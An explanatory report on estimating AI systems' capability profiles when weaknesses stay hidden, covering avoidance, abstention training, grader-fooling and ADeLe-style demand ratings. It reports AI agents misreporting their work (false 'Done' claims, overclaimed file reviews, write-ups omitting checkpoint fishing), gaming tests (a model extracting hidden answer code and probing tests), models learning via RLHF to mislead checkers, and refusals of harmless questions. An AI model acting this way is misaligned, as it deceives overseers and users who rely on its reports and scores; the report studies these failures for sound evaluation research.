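# Inferring the capability profile of an AI system that hides or avoids its weaknesses

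## What a capability profile is and how weaknesses stay out of view

A capability profile lists an AI system's estimated level in each of several abilities or task areas. For a large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot or coding assistant, these might include arithmetic, chart reading, planning and recall of facts. Researchers make these profiles because current systems are uneven. For example, a model that solves competition mathematics can still miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the levels of eight abilities in several AI systems and found roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses in all of them. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions, working out how to achieve a goal, and object permanence (understanding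 that things continue to exist when out of sight) were among the weakest.

Every entry in a capability profile is based on tests. A test exposes a weakness only if the system attempts the task, does so in the way the tester intended, and accurately reports how it went. Current systems often fail to do at least one of these, which leaves entries in the profile missing or wrong.

### Capability and performance

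Capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, while performance is what it actually does on a given test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with two students. One passes an exam by cheating, though she doesn't know the material. The other knows the material but fails because of nerves. Judging ability by marks alone would overestimate the first student and underestimate the second.

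Psychologists usually say "competence" for what this report calls "capability". The most cited definition for AI systems comes from Harding and Sharadin (2024), who hold in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no stand on whether models are agents that try things. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, interprets trying without assuming any inner effort, by considering whether the model succeeds in the cases where its output is best described as directed at the task.

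Burden also shows how the distinction affects a test report. Suppose a system solves 80% of a set of mazes. That figure depends on both the system and the set, so it rises if someone adds easy mazes. The size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve should stay the same when the mix changes. Reporting that size is more useful. It is also harder, because evaluators can't observe a capability directly and have to infer it from performance on many tasks, with some understanding of what each task requires.

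### Why one average hides an uneven profile

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On the strictest score, a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 right answers without a slip. Here is that score for three of the models, in per cent:

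| Model | Overall | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial and positional | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 92.4 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 73.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 68.9 | 93.3 | 83.7 | 62.4 | 47.9 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's overall figure is a fair guide to every column. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's overall figure of 68.9 is a poor guide to most of them. The model is far better at arithmetic than you would expect from that figure, and far worse at reading images. The margins of error are wide because each column is based on only 18 to 51 groups of questions. Hydrogen's ten-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 in maths could be due to chance, but the drop from Hydrogen's maths score to its vision score is too large to be explained that way.

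Weaknesses are even harder to see in a more lenient average, such as Hydrogen's 92.5% accuracy on single attempts at the questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies and users can't tell where it is reliable.

An average can also hide a weakness when a model is compared with people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compared an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people on two benchmarks. The model scored about two standard deviations above the human mean in competition maths and about one below it in visual puzzles. Its average score was about half a standard deviation above the human mean, a level it showed on neither benchmark.

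A tester also cannot safely use experience with people to fill in the untested parts of a profile. When Kelly and colleagues tried their candidate questions on human volunteers, the volunteers did best on vision and worst on maths, the reverse of the models' order.

### Four ways a weakness stays out of view

Splitting an average score into its component scores helps only if those scores exist and are accurate. They may be missing or wrong because the system chooses other tasks, declines the task, succeeds by a different method, or presents a failure as a success.

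A system's choice of tasks can keep a weakness out of view. For example, a manager asks an AI assistant to "help with the quarterly report". The assistant writes fluent commentary but does not reconcile the accounts, so the manager sees only good work. If the assistant is poor at reconciling accounts, leaving that task out is avoidance, meaning behaviour that makes a system less likely to attempt tasks it does badly.

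Partial attempts of this sort are common. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a collection of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. The models worked as agents, opening files and running commands themselves. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, they left at least one file untouched, although every set was small enough for the model to read in full. These runs show that the agents were selective, but establishing avoidance would require evidence that they tended to skip the files they would have handled worst.

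The people who assign the work can produce the same gap. OpenAI estimated that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise may not come entirely from improved capability. If researchers learn which tasks an agent does badly and stop assigning them, its success rate will rise even though the weakness remains.

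A system can also decline a task. Suppose someone photographs a box of tablets and asks a chatbot what the label says, and the chatbot replies that it can't help with medical matters. This is a refusal, which here means any response that declines a task, whatever the reason. If the chatbot had instead replied that the label was too blurred to read, that would have been an abstention, which means giving no answer because of uncertainty or because the question has no answer. Unlike the medical refusal, the abstention gives some evidence about whether the chatbot can read the label.

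Evaluators handle refusals differently. In the file-review study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all three of the tasks that involved code, so Smyth and colleagues judged it on the remaining two, with 40 runs instead of the 100 they had for every other model. Kelly and colleagues scored refusals as failures, reasoning that a model should not refuse harmless, basic questions. This lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Both policies are defensible, but leaving out the refused tasks means Gemini has no results in three task areas, and scoring refusals as failures makes them look the same as wrong answers.

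Sometimes a system gets a task right without using the ability under test. A chatbot that correctly answers a famous riddle may have worked it out, or may have reproduced an answer that appears many times in its training text. Changing the riddle helps to tell these apart. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that made the question different. On a test made up only of the well-known versions, those answers would have passed. Under Harding and Sharadin's account, success through memorisation or gaming the test does not count as the capability, a condition that *Just aware enough* (2026) calls non-coincidence.

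An unusual route can still reflect real ability, though. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a model that adds by looking up memorised sums in a table with one that has learned a general method of addition unlike the human one. Because the second model can also solve new sums, while the first fails on any sum missing from its table, they see no good reason to deny that the second can add. They judge a route by how far it generalises. Psychologists have long faced the problem of interpreting unusual routes in people when they study compensation, which is good performance by another route while the underlying ability stays weak.

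The last way a weakness stays out of view is through a false report of success. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a programmer asked a coding agent to make sure that database tables had the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. The agent wrote the code, two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for tables whose keys already had a certain form, the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims catalogued in the paper. In another case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had put its work on the wrong branch, so the contribution it was supposed to update had not changed.

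Among the incomplete file reviews that Smyth and colleagues examined, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete, and a further 27.5% did not mention the gap. *AgentSWE* (2026), which used a much smaller sample, had models build software agents and compared their final reports with the record of their actions. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. On that evidence, an admission of failure is more reliable than a claim of success, though 21 reports is a small sample.

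### Strengths stay hidden too

Like the nervous student, AI systems can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar problem in language models, found in an experiment by Hu and Frank on English grammar. The models often did worse when asked outright which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", than when the experimenters checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The direct question also required an explicit judgement about grammar, a demand unrelated to the models' sensitivity to grammar.

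Too little computation can hide a strength as well. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on their strict measure with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and 44.7% with reasoning at a high setting. Extra reasoning helps some skills more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, it gained 42.4 points in maths but only 3.1 in vision. Its low-effort maths score therefore mostly reflected the test conditions. The vision score may reflect a real limit, or some other obstacle that extra reasoning doesn't remove.

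Human test theory tends to treat such slips as random noise that averages out over many questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, argues that current AI systems break this assumption because wording, distractors and formatting shift their results systematically. Asking a hundred questions in the same awkward format may then give the same misleading score as asking a few, but make it look more precise.

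A low or missing result is hard to interpret because it can have different causes. One system may leave a chart question blank because it reads charts badly. Another may read charts well but have a filter that blocks the request. If blanks are scored as zero, both get a low score, as does a capable system that gets the answer format wrong. A weakness can also be recorded as a pass if the system reaches the answer by another route or falsely reports success. It then shows up as a low score only after someone changes the question or checks the work, and that score needs the same scrutiny as any other.

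### What "hides" and "avoids" mean here

None of the four ways requires intent. The refusals that Kelly and colleagues counted were responses that the provider's safety filter had blocked. A model that answers the old version of a riddle may have no aim beyond answering. Even a false "Done" can be an honest mistake, and researchers' definitions allow for this. Smyth and colleagues call a report an overclaim when the agent's own record contradicts it, and they infer nothing about motive. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, uses a stricter standard. It applies the word "deception" only where the record shows that the agent was aware of a failure, unfinished work or a check it never ran, and reported otherwise. An agent that saw only passing tests and said so has made an error if hidden tests later fail. In what follows, "hides" and "avoids" describe effects on what an evaluator can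 see, unless there is evidence of intent. Deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, known as sandbagging, is one of several possible causes and requires separate evidence.

Evaluators can get different information about a system by changing the test conditions. In a free-choice trial, the system may decline a task or pick another, so evaluators can study its choices as well as its answers. In a forced trial, the system must attempt the task it is given, so evaluators get a result even on tasks it would have avoided. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or extra training to bring out a system's best performance, which helps evaluators avoid mistaking a hidden strength for a weakness.

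Each of these adds evidence, but none is enough on its own to infer a capability from a score. A forced attempt can still fail because of the format, and elicitation that brings no improvement may have been done poorly. The evaluator usually ends up with a profile in which some entries rest on solid results, some on passes of doubtful origin and some on no results. The evaluator then has to work out what to conclude about the task areas where results are missing or misleading.

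## How training teaches a system to avoid or disguise what it does badly

Some missing and misleading results come from the way developers score AI systems. If a wrong answer loses more points than a blank, a system scores higher by skipping hard questions. If the grader can't recognise a wrong answer, a system can score just as well by making its failures look like successes. Training on these scores turns both behaviours into habits, which can change a great deal while the system's ability stays the same.

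### When answering pays

Imagine a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The test's author chooses t, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed adding a rule of this kind to the instructions of ordinary AI benchmarks. If a system's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

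p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is always positive, gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining only when p is greater than t. With t = 0, a wrong answer has no penalty, so even a wild guess is worth making. With t = 0.5, an error loses 1 point, and the system should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points, and the system needs to be more than 90% sure.

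Suppose a system faces 100 questions. Its chance of being right is 95% on 40 of them, 70% on another 30 and 10% on the last 30. If it knows these chances and follows the rule, it can expect these results:

| t | Cost of an error | Questions attempted | Right | Wrong | Share of attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 62 | 38 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 59 | 11 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

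The system has the same ability in every row. Judged only by the last column, the bottom row looks like a much better system, while the top row looks best by the number of right answers. The blanks are also concentrated in the questions the system is worst at, so at t = 0.9 the results include no answers to its weakest 30 questions.

### How scoring encourages guessing

Language models start making some errors during pretraining, when they learn to predict text from a huge collection of documents, before anyone grades their answers. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce false statements even if every document were true. They prove that a model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements in an even mixture of true and false ones. Some facts follow no pattern that would help a model classify them. A model can learn spelling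 from patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later stages, known together as post-training, could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but models often still answer when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

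"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' guessing to the way benchmarks are scored. Of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined, nine gave no more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer, so a model could only gain by guessing. The exception, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale, where "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 and an answer containing factual errors could get 5 or 6.

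A benchmark can shape a model's behaviour even if nobody trains on it, because developers use scores to choose between versions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question twice and withheld the answer if the two responses disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a 1-point penalty for errors, the same change raised Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

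An earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), suggested that avoidance fades as models develop. It compared GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The early models often avoided the question. Larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, avoided fewer questions and got more right. But they also gave many more plausible wrong answers, including on hard questions where human checkers often missed the error.

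Later results show that the trend can reverse. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini left only 2.6% of questions unanswered, while the newer GPT-5-mini left 63.2%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, with 20.6% right against 16.0%, but it got 76.8% wrong against GPT-5-mini's 20.8%. Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's unanswered share fell to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

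The instruction changed how often GPT-5-mini attempted a question without changing the model itself. It attempted an extra 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. If its other answers stayed much the same, it got about 9% of the extra questions right, compared with 43% of those it had answered without the instruction. This suggests that it had mostly been skipping questions it would have gotten wrong.

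Models do not follow such rules perfectly. When Kalai and colleagues stated higher thresholds, four leading models of the time abstained more often, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model on the scoring rule through reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Suppose a model produces six wrong answers, one right answer and one abstention. If errors are penalized, the abstention scores above most of the other responses, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on similar questions. Without a penalty, the abstention scores no better than a wrong answer, and training makes the model more likely to guess.

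Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, applied this method to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-14B. They rescaled the threshold rule so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and an abstention earns 0. In early experiments, they trained some copies of the model this way and others with a reward only for right answers, then scored both with a penalty for errors. The copies trained with the penalty scored higher by 0.17 points per question on one set of trivia questions and 0.31 on another. Two smaller models also scored higher on both sets when trained with the penalty.

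The main experiment compared four variants of the training, each run three times on 504 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. For comparison, Terven and colleagues also tested three filters on the original model's answers. The first asked the model whether its answer was true and released the answer if the model's confidence exceeded the threshold t. The second did the same after adjusting the confidence scores to match how often the answers were right. The third used a separately trained copy of the model, the selector, to judge the answers.

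The table shows average results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from another collection, NQ-Open. It includes the reinforcement learning variants that answered most and least often on NQ-Open. A system that always abstained would score 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Errors among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Errors among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
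| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.14 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning, most answers | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.03 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning, fewest answers | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.01 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.02 |
| Filter, unadjusted confidence | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.08 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.23 |
| Filter, adjusted confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.02 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.03 |
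| Filter, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.04 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.01 |

All three filters worked on the same answers from the same unchanged model and differed only in which answers they released. Yet the share of TriviaQA questions answered ranged from about 20% to 71%. Differences in ability can't explain this range, because the model was the same throughout.

Reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because it can change the answers as well as the decision to give them. It cut errors sharply, but it also reduced right answers from about 45 per 100 TriviaQA questions to between 20 and 32. The retrained models may have declined questions they could still answer, or they may have become worse at answering them. Terven and colleagues did not force the models to answer, so the results can't separate these explanations. The differences between the four variants also varied too much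 from run to run to establish that any variant was better than another.

The training made the model abstain more often overall but didn't teach it to use the threshold well. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the two variants trained on a range of thresholds answered only about 2 percentage points fewer TriviaQA questions. This is partly because of the method: if all the sampled responses to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. The penalty can therefore teach the model to abstain on a question only if the model already sometimes abstains on it.

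The results transferred poorly to NQ-Open, where every method did worse than always abstaining. Strict grading may explain some of this, since it rejected correct answers worded differently from the listed ones. After a person reviewed some of the grading, the selector's score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to show whether answering helped or hurt.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, had more success with a different kind of abstention. They trained models to decline problems that nobody could solve because a necessary fact was missing, using only one example. It was a question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call that gave the rate after the sixteenth minute but not before it. They gave one copy of a Qwen3 model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the problem was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. They then adjusted a second copy, which had no such instruction,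 to respond more like the first, and ten rounds of adjustment were enough.

On 744 new problems in mathematics, history and science, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 47.0% to 86.1% on unanswerable problems and fell from 90.6% to 87.1% on answerable ones. Needless caution could account for most of that fall, because the model's abstentions on answerable problems rose from none to 3.2%. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and repeated the training, the model did no better on unanswerable problems than before.

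Before training, the model's written reasoning already identified missing information in nearly four out of five unanswerable problems, but the model still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. After training, that rate fell to 4.5%. Li and Gu also used a simple classifier to detect missing information from the model's internal activity. The classifier worked about equally well before and after training, which suggests that training mainly changed what the model did with information it already had.

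The method has limits. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved only from 53.5% to 64.1% on unanswerable problems, and it had scored higher partway through training. Li and Gu also warn that further training makes even the larger models abstain more on hard science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can look like missing information in the question. Training meant to stop unsupported answers then starts to produce avoidance.

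One possible reason this training transferred across subjects, when abstention on trivia did not, is that a missing rate is visible in the question. To abstain well on trivia, a model has to judge its own knowledge, and a judgement tuned on one set of questions may be wrong for another. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

Together, these experiments show that a model's attempt rate depends on a rule for when to try, which developers can change without changing the model's ability. If an updated model is more accurate than the previous version on the charts it attempts, it may read charts better, or it may have learned to decline the difficult ones.

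### Rewarding answers that look right

The threshold rule holds only if the grader can recognise a wrong answer. If a wrong answer has a chance q of passing, the total chance of a pass is p + (1 − p)q, and the system gains by answering when this is greater than t. With t = 0.9 and a grader who passes half of all wrong answers, this happens whenever p is above 0.8. If the grader passes 90% of wrong answers, the system gains by answering almost anything.

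A system can also earn more passes by raising q, the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer. The reward is the same whether the system has become better at the task or better at making errors that the grader misses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people are likely to approve of. People had a few minutes to check each answer about a long passage or each computer program. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that the checkers accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

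The models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the checkers' simple tests and were harder to read. Wen and colleagues did not set out to train deception, so the experiment shows that ordinary rewards for approval can be enough to produce it. The experiment leaves open how large the effect is when graders have more time or better tools.

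Automated graders make mistakes too. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept incorrect long answers, even in mathematics. Models can also exploit tests that run code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. The evaluator's prompts may affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may not be a fixed trait of the model.

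The research group Epoch AI also tested the same model's ability to do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, while Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

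Both models had reported better results than this. They had rerun nearly identical training many times, which makes a good score by chance more likely. The records of their work show that both recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also presented their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue and that the problem was omission. They leave open whether the models meant to cheat, were confused or behaved incoherently.

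A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest on the same task, partly by reimplementing the human technique. It had probably seen the technique in training, but it did not mention the source. A grader who looked only at the score and the write-up could have credited the model with inventing the technique.

These cases show that current models sometimes disguise weak results, but they don't establish why. Rewards for work that looks successful are a plausible cause, and Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that they can have this effect. Confirming that cause for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 would require comparing versions of the model trained with and without those rewards.

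### Do systems avoid weak areas without being trained to abstain?

It is less clear whether systems in everyday use avoid their weak areas when nobody has trained them to abstain, but there is a reasonable argument that they would. In open-ended tasks, a system can choose which parts to do. If graders notice a botched calculation more readily than a missing one, training will favour leaving the calculation out, even if no one rewards "I don't know". The assistant that left the quarterly accounts unreconciled may have learned to do so this way.

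There is little evidence that training teaches a system to avoid or disguise what it does badly. GPT-5-mini mostly skipped questions it would have failed, but the SimpleQA comparison doesn't show which part of its training caused that. The unread files in Smyth and colleagues' study are also inconclusive.

In other results, models attempt tasks they do badly instead of avoiding them. Before its abstention training, Qwen3-14B answered 79.4% of TriviaQA questions despite instructions to abstain when unsure, and it got 42.9% of those answers wrong. The models in the Epoch AI study kept working on a task they were failing and overstated the outcome. Models often attempt too much, particularly on short questions, unless their training or instructions discourage it.

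To show that a model can learn to avoid tasks without being rewarded for it, researchers would need a model whose training they know in full and whose rewards never favoured abstaining. They would also need to know how well it does on the tasks it avoids. Outsiders rarely have the training records of commercial systems, so the idea that those systems learned avoidance without being rewarded for it remains a conjecture.

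## Building a profile from test results

The easiest system to profile is one that attempts every question and uses the ability the question is meant to test. Corrections for avoidance, refusal and substitute methods all start from this case. Even here, a list of scores isn't enough, because scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the profiling method of the same name, gives the example of tests labelled "reasoning", where the same model can score above 90% on the less demanding ones and below 15% on the more demanding ones.

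### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", separates ability from difficulty by first rating how demanding each question is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) used it to profile 15 language models.

The method has rubrics for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe. Five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, both of which make it harder without requiring a particular skill. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* explains that in most of the knowledge rubrics, level 1 corresponds to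 elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study.

A question can demand a lot of one ability and none of another. In a classic test of social understanding, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be rated 4 for its demand on understanding other minds and 0 for its demand on quantitative reasoning.

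OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks in this way. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The ratings also showed that many benchmarks test more than their designers intended. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a low score on it could come from any of several weaknesses.

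### Reading an ability off a curve

Next, the evaluator runs a model on all the questions and looks at one kind of demand at a time. A question that needs level 2 logic may also need level 5 chemistry, so a failure on it would reveal little about the model's logic. ADeLe therefore measures each demand using only the questions in which no other demand is rated higher. For knowledge of natural science, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

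The evaluator then plots the share of correct answers at each demand level and fits an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, s is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the chance of success is one half, so the ability score is the demand level at which the model gets half the questions right. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 in natural science. It gets more than half the questions right at level 3, even more at level 2, and fewer than half at level 5.

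Like the largest maze in Burden's example, this ability score shouldn't change with the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. Zhou and colleagues (2025) pointed out in their preprint that repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would push that figure below 40%. Llama's success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability score would still be 4.3.

Repeating the procedure for every dimension gives a profile of 18 abilities. Among the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics. They also did better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested that.

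An evaluator can compare such a profile with the demands of a new question. For example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is two levels above the system's ability.

### How well demand ratings predict success

To test how well they could predict a language model's success on individual questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each language model. Each predictor learned from the demand ratings and the language model's past results, without using the 18 ability scores directly. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

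| What was new to the predictor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Questions only, from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 |

On new tasks, the demand ratings predicted success better than a version of Llama that was trained to predict it from the text of the question and scored 0.79. Microsoft's summary gives ADeLe's accuracy on new tasks as about 88% for models like GPT-4o. The closest figure in the preprint is an AUROC of 0.88, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions and is for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks was 0.85.

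Prediction weakened most on new benchmarks, mainly for the reasoning models, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. Twenty benchmarks don't cover every combination of demands, so a new benchmark can require one that was absent from the predictor's training data. There were also too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models.

The second problem has become worse as models have improved. No question in the first version of ADeLe has a rating above level 5, yet *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found at least one model with an ability above 5 on every dimension. Scores above 5 are extrapolations that depend on ADeLe's assumption that success falls to zero by level 20. The questions are also text only, so ADeLe can't yet profile the visual weaknesses that stand out in other tests.

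An evaluator can trust the forecasts more than the labels on the 18 abilities, because good predictions don't prove that the abilities are real and separate. Zhou and colleagues got comparably good predictions from only six of the dimensions. The ADeLe Team now says that the initial choice of dimensions matters little if evaluators then test which ones predict success.

The way ADeLe selects questions creates a further problem for uneven systems. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a system with an ability of 6 in formal science, which includes mathematics, and only 1 in natural science. On a question that requires level 4 formal science and level 3 natural science, the system probably fails for lack of natural science. But ADeLe counts the failure against formal science, because that is the higher demand, and leaves the question out of the natural science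 estimate. A weakness in one area can therefore lower the score in another, which makes the system look more even than it is.

### Estimating several abilities together

One way to reduce this problem is to estimate all the abilities at once. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, published in August 2026, does this with Bayesian statistics. The calculation starts with a broad range of plausible levels for each ability. Each pass or failure then makes some combinations of levels more plausible and others less. The final range for each ability stays wide where the questions provide little evidence. The calculation leaves out questions the system never attempted, so the estimates can still be misleading when results are missing for a reason.

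The calculation turns on the margin, which is the system's level on an ability minus the level the question demands. Most questions demand several abilities, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining several margins into one chance of success. A simple rule is to take the average, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. Another is to use only the lowest margin, so that the weakest ability decides the result. "Soft-min" pooling lies between the two:

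combined margin = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

A low margin has far more influence on this result than a high one, and the number τ controls how much more. The rule behaves like an average when τ is close to 0 and like the strict minimum when τ is very high. The study set τ to 1.

Suppose a question demands level 3 language and level 3 planning, and a system has level 5 language and level 1 planning. Its margins are +2 and −2. If a combined margin of 0 means a 50% chance of success, averaging the margins gives this system a 50% chance, the same as a system at level 3 on both. Soft-min gives a combined margin of −1.32, or a 21% chance.

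Profiling runs the calculation in the opposite direction. The evaluator sees the results and has to infer the abilities. Suppose the evaluator already knows that the language level is 5, and the system passes half of these questions. The rule then determines how weak its planning must be:

| Rule | Predicted success if planning is 1 | Planning level inferred from 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 1.0 |
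| Soft-min (τ = 1) | 21% | 2.4 |
| Strict minimum | 12% | 3.0 |

Two evaluators would infer different planning weaknesses from the same results, one serious and one mild. If a system's weakest ability really limits its performance on the tasks, an evaluator who averages abilities will overestimate an uneven system's chances on a new task. That evaluator will also infer a more severe weakness than the system has, because under averaging only a severe weakness could offset such a strong language score.

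The right rule depends on the task. According to the study, someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned the actions involved. But good planning can make up for a poor memory for things one has to do later.

To choose a value for τ, the researchers simulated 20 agents with known profiles and checked how well the method recovered them. With averaging, the correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.79 across the eight abilities and 0.61 for the worst of them. With τ at 1, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.76. But the simulated agents passed or failed by the same rule the method used to profile them, so the simulation shows only that the method works if tasks follow that rule. Nobody has yet checked whether real tasks do.

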